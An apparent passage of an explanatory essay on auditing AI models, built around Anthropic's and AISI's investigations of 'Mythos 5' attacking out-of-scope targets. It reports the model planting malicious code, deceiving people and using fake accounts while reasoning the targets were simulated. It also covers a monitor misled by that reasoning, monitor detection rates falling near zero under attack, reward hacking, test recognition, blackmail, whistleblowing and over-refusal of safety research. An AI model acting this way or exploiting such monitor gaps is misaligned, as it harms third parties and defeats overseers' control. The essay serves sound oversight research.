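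The 5.5% does not show that the attack would usually have continued indefinitely. If each run had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. If instead some runs were likely to stop and others were not, many might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The internal model also showed a milder form of Mythos 5's bias. While deliberating, it classed 31% of the evidence as real, whereas fresh instances classed 66% of the same evidence as real. But after Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. The lack of an acceptable way to quit probably contributed to what it did after that discovery in the actual incident.

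### Recreating the incident

The transcripts come from only a few runs, so Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor simulated the environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

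The other models' rates do not show steady improvement with each release. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, both lower than the two newer models, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 12%. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier. The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to elicit bad behaviour.

In every run with severe harm, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in its reasoning. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its severe-harm runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. The models were right this time that the situation was fake, so the replication cannot show whether Mythos 5 reached its view of the environment through bias. It does show that Mythos 5 is unusually willing to take such actions in exercises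 of this kind, but not how often the newer models would act this way against targets they thought were real.

AISI's larger evaluation supports the ranking but raises another doubt about the newer models. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60% of samples, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The newer models' rates are so far below those in Anthropic's evaluation that the details of the test must strongly affect the results, although the two evaluations also counted different actions.

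Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, whereas newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved better because they recognised the test, which is a serious alternative to Anthropic's explanation that improved training was responsible. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by intervening on evaluation awareness, as in the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

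AISI largely agrees with Anthropic about the reasoning itself. It listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. All 15 kinds favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some of that one-sidedness is expected, because the maintainer was real and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be invalid. The comparison with less capable Claude models is better evidence of bias. Those models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability can't explain Mythos 5's.

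### The monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also ran the transcripts through a monitoring system it uses to review agents' work afterwards. The first stage is a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 instructed to look mainly for sabotage. It is also meant to catch unusually reckless actions. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcripts and left the messages, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%.

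Since the actions were identical in both versions, the reasoning caused the difference. Mythos 5's repeated statements that the environment was simulated had led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. This doesn't require that Mythos 5 intended to deceive, because a sincere mistake would have had the same effect. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless runs the monitor would flag without the reasoning, which anyone considering removing the reasoning permanently would need to know.

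Removing the reasoning would also have hidden the internal research model's incident. The monitor caught it only because the model wrote about the harm it had done, and flagged nothing when given only the actions. A developer could run the monitor on each transcript with and without the reasoning, and investigate if it flags either version. The live blocking monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents caught these behaviours reliably.

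### Searching the training data

To find out where the biased reasoning came from, Anthropic first measured it across models. It ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each, and a grader scored the bias from 1 (least) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older models scored between 4.5 and 5.9, while its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, scored below 2. Because Mythos 5 scored no worse than most of its predecessors, the measure does not capture everything that made its behaviour in the exercises unusual.

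Anthropic then searched the models' reinforcement learning runs. A classifier found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. Most involved shortcuts, such as breaking a rule because the tests would not check it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, where flaws sometimes made the intended solution impossible.

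The behaviour did not become more frequent, so Anthropic infers that training did not consistently reward it. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. A general tendency can form while its visible instances become rarer, and the mild cases may have little to do with the severe one.

Comparing two training branches is more informative. Both started from the same checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, where the average bias score was about 5.2. In the branch with more alignment tasks, such as impossible problems on which a model earns reward for accepting failure, the score fell to about 2.8. In the branch that became Mythos 5, it fell only to 4.1. Anthropic had left some early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed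 to Mythos 5's misalignment.

The comparison supports a claim about prevention, but each branch had only one training run, so the result could partly reflect chance. The comparison does not identify what caused the bias already present at the shared checkpoint.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason models differed in a related test of attempts to leave a sandbox. In another experiment, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks vulnerable to cheating. That version carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so. This is good evidence that training on such tasks can produce severe misbehaviour. However, Mythos 5 was one of those eight production models, so the result does not establish that reward hacking caused its incident, and Anthropic reports no single root cause.

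### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts from its own incident.

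As of early December 2026, METR had not published findings on the incidents. Its October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate and based only on that risk report. AISI's study is the closest thing to an outside check so far, but its researchers studied a different incident and shared and discussed findings with Anthropic throughout. They also lacked the details of Mythos 5's training needed to test Anthropic's account of why newer models behave better.

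## Writing an audit protocol that matches claims to evidence

Auditors can spot gaps like AISI's lack of training details early by first working out what evidence each claim needs and what access they need to gather it. The table below covers the six kinds of claim listed earlier, plus claims about a model's stated reasons and claims that a behaviour is absent. The wording in the last column describes the coding agent that deletes its monitor, and the figures are invented.

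| Claim | Minimum test | Access needed | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs at some rate | Count it in a random sample of the relevant tasks | Sampling | "The agent deleted its monitor in 1.2% of tasks (95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%)" |
| A signal predicts the behaviour | Fix the threshold, then score new runs and check some that the signal did not flag | Sampling, plus written reasoning or activations, depending on the signal | "The probe flagged 30 of 1,000 runs, including 10 of the 12 deletions" |
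| A stated reason influences the behaviour | Remove the reason from the written reasoning and let the model continue; do the same with an unrelated sentence | Sampling, plus written reasoning that the auditor can edit | "Removing remarks about speed lowered the deletion rate" |
| A feature of the situation drives the behaviour | Edit the feature and compare the result with a placebo edit, over many runs | Sampling, with control of the prompt, files and tools | "In these tasks, adding a deadline raised the deletion rate from 1% to 6%" |
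| An internal representation carries the effect | Patch or steer it, with random and matched directions as controls | Activations, with permission to change them | "Patching this direction removed about four fifths of the deadline's effect" |
| A circuit computes the behaviour | Run the circuit alone, test the swaps it predicts and look for other circuits that pass | Weights | "This circuit can reproduce most of the behaviour on these prompts" |
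| Part of training produced the behaviour | Train matched models with and without the data, using several random seeds | Weights, training data and the means to retrain | "Removing these tasks from training lowered the deletion rate in this model" |
| The behaviour is absent | Search with a method whose detection rate the auditor has measured on known cases | Whatever the search requires | "The search found no cases; it finds 83% of known cases of this kind" |

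Claims about motive have no row because no single test can establish a motive. Even after several edits that distinguish between the rival motives, the auditor could say at most that the results fit one motive better than the others considered.

Outside auditors can study a model's internals without a copy of the weights if the developer lets them read and change activations through a controlled interface. This access is enough for the row on internal representations.

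### A finding before and after correction

An auditor who has the probe results and the deadline experiment might be tempted to write:

> Our deception probe shows that the agent deletes its monitor to avoid oversight.

The same evidence supports a longer and less dramatic statement:

> In 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, the agent deleted its monitor 12 times. A probe trained on examples of deceptive text flagged 30 runs, including 10 of those 12. In a separate experiment, adding a deadline raised the deletion rate from 1% to 6%. The auditors did not test whether the information the probe detects affects the agent's actions. The results are compatible with the agent trying to save time or trying to avoid oversight.

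The corrected version describes the probe by its training data instead of by the property someone hoped it would detect. It also shows the developer which experiment is missing. Anthropic made the same kind of correction when it withdrew its claim about what Mythos 5 had believed.

### The protocol

The order of the steps matters, because auditors who have seen the results can easily adjust a claim or a threshold to fit them.

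1. Register the claim and its rivals. The auditors write down the claim, the action it would justify, the other explanations they can think of and the results that would make them abandon the claim. They give a dated copy to someone outside the team. They can still pursue ideas that occur to them later, but they label the results as exploratory.
2. Fix the measure and the threshold. The auditors decide what counts as a deletion (for instance, whether switching the monitor off for ten minutes does), who judges each run and how many runs they need. If an AI model does the judging, people label a sample by hand to check it. The auditors also set a standard for success, such as a probe that catches at least 80% of deletions. The probe in the example caught 83%, but with only 12 deletions the 95% interval runs from 52% to 98%, so the auditors could not yet say that it meets the standard.
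3. Run the controls. For a probe, these include shuffled labels, a randomised network and a classifier that sees only the text. The auditors also try the method on a case where they know the answer. These checks are cheap compared with most interventions and may make some of them unnecessary.
4. Intervene. The auditors begin with the cheapest change that separates the rival explanations, which is usually an edit to the prompt or files. They move on to activations if the remaining explanations differ only in what happens inside the model.
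5. Replicate on held-out cases. One person keeps back a set of tasks that nobody uses to choose edits, directions or thresholds. Some of these tasks should come from different projects, because a fresh sample from the same project would share its peculiarities.
6. Report failures. The auditors list every edit and direction they tried, the responses they discarded and the results that went against the claim. A direction that changes behaviour means less if it was the only one of 14 to do so.

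Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar approach to fixing misaligned behaviour. Anthropic treats its audits and monitoring as a held-out test and does not train against them. When they reveal a problem, researchers build a simple evaluation that recreates it and test fixes on that evaluation. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the evaluation nor the audits and monitoring.

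In one case, Claude models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Researchers showed experimentally that certain stylistic features of prompts caused refusals, and traced this to an imbalance between two kinds of safety training data, which they then corrected. The new training included no AI safety research requests, so it did not directly teach the model to accept them, and a subsequent drop in refusals of such requests would be good evidence for the diagnosis.

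### Reporting that a search found nothing

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only to the extent that it would have found something. Let d be the search's detection rate, the chance that it raises an alarm if the behaviour is present, and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that it does so if the behaviour is absent. By Bayes' rule, when the search raises no alarm,

odds of presence afterwards = odds of presence before × (1 − d)/(1 − f).

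If the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the false-alarm rate is 2%, a clean result has these effects:

| Detection rate | Chance that the behaviour is present after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 43% | 6% |
| 72% | 3% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The same adjustment applies to rates. The earlier limit of about 0.3% for a behaviour that never appears in 1,000 runs holds only if the auditor would notice every case. If the auditor relies on a probe that catches 43% of cases, like the median result for lies described earlier, the limit rises to about 0.7%.

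Auditors can measure detection rates only on cases they know about, and the rate can vary enormously from one kind of case to another. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reviews what Mythos Preview does inside the company. The version in use in April had these detection rates:

| Test material | Detected |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Hard benchmark transcripts | 87% |
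| The same, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| The best attack strategy devised by a METR tester | About 0% |

The row with harmless text on both sides is less like real use, because Anthropic runs the monitor many times over a long transcript. Still, a report that quoted only the top row would badly mislead readers about what a lack of alarms means. Auditors should quote the rate for the cases most like the danger in question, along with the worst rate they know of.

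Planted behaviours can also reveal an audit's blind spots. Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after the model had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. Its alignment audit missed this behaviour, but its monitoring of everyday use detected it. Anthropic concluded that its audits may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations they cover. An audit that finds no problems should therefore list the situations it covered.

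The search for more incidents like Mythos 5's shows how to interpret a large negative result. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The search was large, but its detection rate rests on four cases. Finding all four is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater because Anthropic already knew about those four incidents when it designed the search, and because an incident with none of the signs the first scan looked for would never have reached the second. Anthropic can fairly claim that it found no other incident of similar severity among transcripts with recognisable signs of internet access.

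### Stating the assumptions

A positive result can also mislead. For example, patching a dormant pathway can reproduce a behaviour perfectly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state the assumptions that connect their results to their causal claims. They examined ten papers from four areas of interpretability, and none had a section on those assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them explicitly.

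Five of the ten papers used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately explaining why the measure identified the cause. Three more did the same, with some caveats. The other two separated what the measure showed from whether it identified the cause, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds little evidence, because they saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract seldom shows whether a paper has one. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a measure for an argument, depending on how they resolved disagreements. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

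Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the audit cannot show how common the problem is across the field. Some of the coding seems harsh. They record no test that could have falsified the claims in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which they describe as a study of ten attention heads. The circuit has 26 heads, and it partly failed a completeness test that checked an important assumption, though Wang and colleagues did not call it an assumption.

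The proposed remedy does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
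5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

An auditor who claims that a direction carries the deadline's effect would list at least two assumptions: that the tasks with and without a deadline differ only in the deadline, and that the patch does not work through a dormant pathway. The auditor could test the second assumption by checking whether every part of the direction varies in ordinary runs. If that assumption fails, the auditor can claim only that changing the direction can change the deletion rate.

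Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. The fourth requirement offers some protection, because a test is harder to copy from another paper than a list of assumptions is.

### How developers and reviewers use causal evidence

Anthropic's risk reports use interpretability as one source of evidence among several. For its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had interpretability researchers spend several person-weeks looking for problems. It judged that they would probably have caught misaligned goals active in many contexts, but probably not misalignment confined to contexts they did not study. The distinction is useful, but it rests on judgement rather than a measured detection rate. Anthropic also wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict by studying a model in isolation.

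The April update includes some causal evidence. Suppressing representations of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model was not concealing worse behaviour, but acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal it. Anthropic did not use steering in its most realistic tests. Its main reassurance comes from observational evidence, gathered by monitoring real use inside the company.

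Observed behaviour also led the company to change its overall rating. The August report raised the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents.

METR's October 2026 review of that report's misalignment section shows what an outside reader can conclude without running experiments. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were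 not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A reviewer can make this criticism of a negative result by asking what the tests would have missed. To find out why a model behaves well, METR would have needed to run or direct its own experiments.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for state-of-the-art evaluations that are internally valid, reproducible and informative about conditions outside the test. The chapter's examples of good practice include adequate sample sizes and controls for confounding variables. It also calls for developers to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and to give evaluation teams suitable access, which can include access to activations.

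The Code comes closer to a causal standard than the other documents discussed here, because an evaluator who ignores an obvious confounder would not satisfy it. But it does not require anyone to find the cause of a behaviour, and a developer could comply using behavioural tests alone. Anthropic does not impose such a requirement on itself in its risk reports, and METR has no power to impose one.

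### Proposals on auditor access

In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send prompts and read outputs will miss too much. They described two other kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors study the model's activations and weights and fine-tune it, while "outside-the-box" access gives them information such as training data, documentation and internal test results. White-box access lets auditors test the claims about representations and circuits in the table at the start of this section, and testing the claims about training requires both white-box and outside-the-box access.

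More recent proposals focus on institutions. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from audits limited in time and scope to continuous verification that could withstand attempts at deception. The levels describe how much confidence an audit should provide and how deeply auditors should be able to look, but they do not require findings about a model's behaviour to identify what caused that behaviour.

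Evaluators' access has grown quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators access that would help them assess training processes as well as finished models. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that, from October 15, six METR staff could use the company's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. According to the article, Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

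An audit report can still redact confidential information. METR freely published the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR sensibly listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which parts of the argument they have to trust because they cannot check them.

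Gyges (2026) questions whether METR's arrangement with Anthropic amounts to oversight in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. He argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. These concerns are reasonable, and they give auditors another reason to publish their predictions, controls and failed tests, which outsiders can judge without trusting the people involved.

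Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" may be premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can verify that a company followed its own procedure, but that has limited value if nobody knows whether the procedure works. A rule that required causal evidence today would face the same difficulty, particularly for circuits. A more realistic rule would require auditors to state what kind of claim they are making and show the test behind it.

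### Cost, security and delay

The cost of causal evidence depends heavily on the claim. A prompt experiment with 90 runs of each version is cheap for most developers, whereas training a leading model several times over is not. For a given decision, a test is worth running if

(chance that it reveals the planned fix to be wrong) × (harm avoided) > (cost of the test) + (harm from the delay).

Suppose the coding agent performs 10,000 tasks a day and deletes its monitor in 1.2% of them, or 120 times a day. If the planned fix has a one in five chance of addressing the wrong cause and doing nothing, deploying it untested would mean an average of 24 avoidable deletions a day until someone notices. That risk easily justifies 180 test runs, but not a circuit study that would take months and lead to the same fix.

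Security is a stronger objection to some forms of access than to others. Copies of the weights could leak, and details of training could help competitors. Casper and colleagues suggested that developers could reduce these risks with controlled interfaces, secure on-site research and legal agreements. METR's embedded staff show that on-site access is feasible, though the redactions show that it does not remove the security concerns about publishing. The audit's results can also be a security risk, since a detailed account of which attacks a monitor misses could help a future model or a human attacker exploit the gaps. Auditors can give the full detection rates to the developer and a second reviewer, and tell the public that they have withheld some of the rates.

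Developers can take some precautions before they know why a model is misbehaving, and waiting can do harm. Blocking internet access or suspending an agent makes sense under almost any explanation. Anthropic announced security and training changes in August while its detailed analysis of the incidents was still under way. A developer can make changes like the security ones immediately, then look for the cause before relying on a fix that would work only if a particular explanation is right.

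Looking for causes can leave known problems unfixed for a long time. Anthropic took several months to develop its remedy for blackmail, and it has deliberately left some behaviours alone, including unauthorised whistleblowing, because it has not done the analysis that a principled fix would require. That is defensible for a rare behaviour, but it would be a poor reason to leave a common and dangerous one unfixed.

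Acting on the wrong cause may also lead a developer to relax its safeguards, which can be worse than wasting a fix. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the newer models' better behaviour. If the models had only recognised the test, a developer that credited training and gave them more freedom would be removing protection it still needed.
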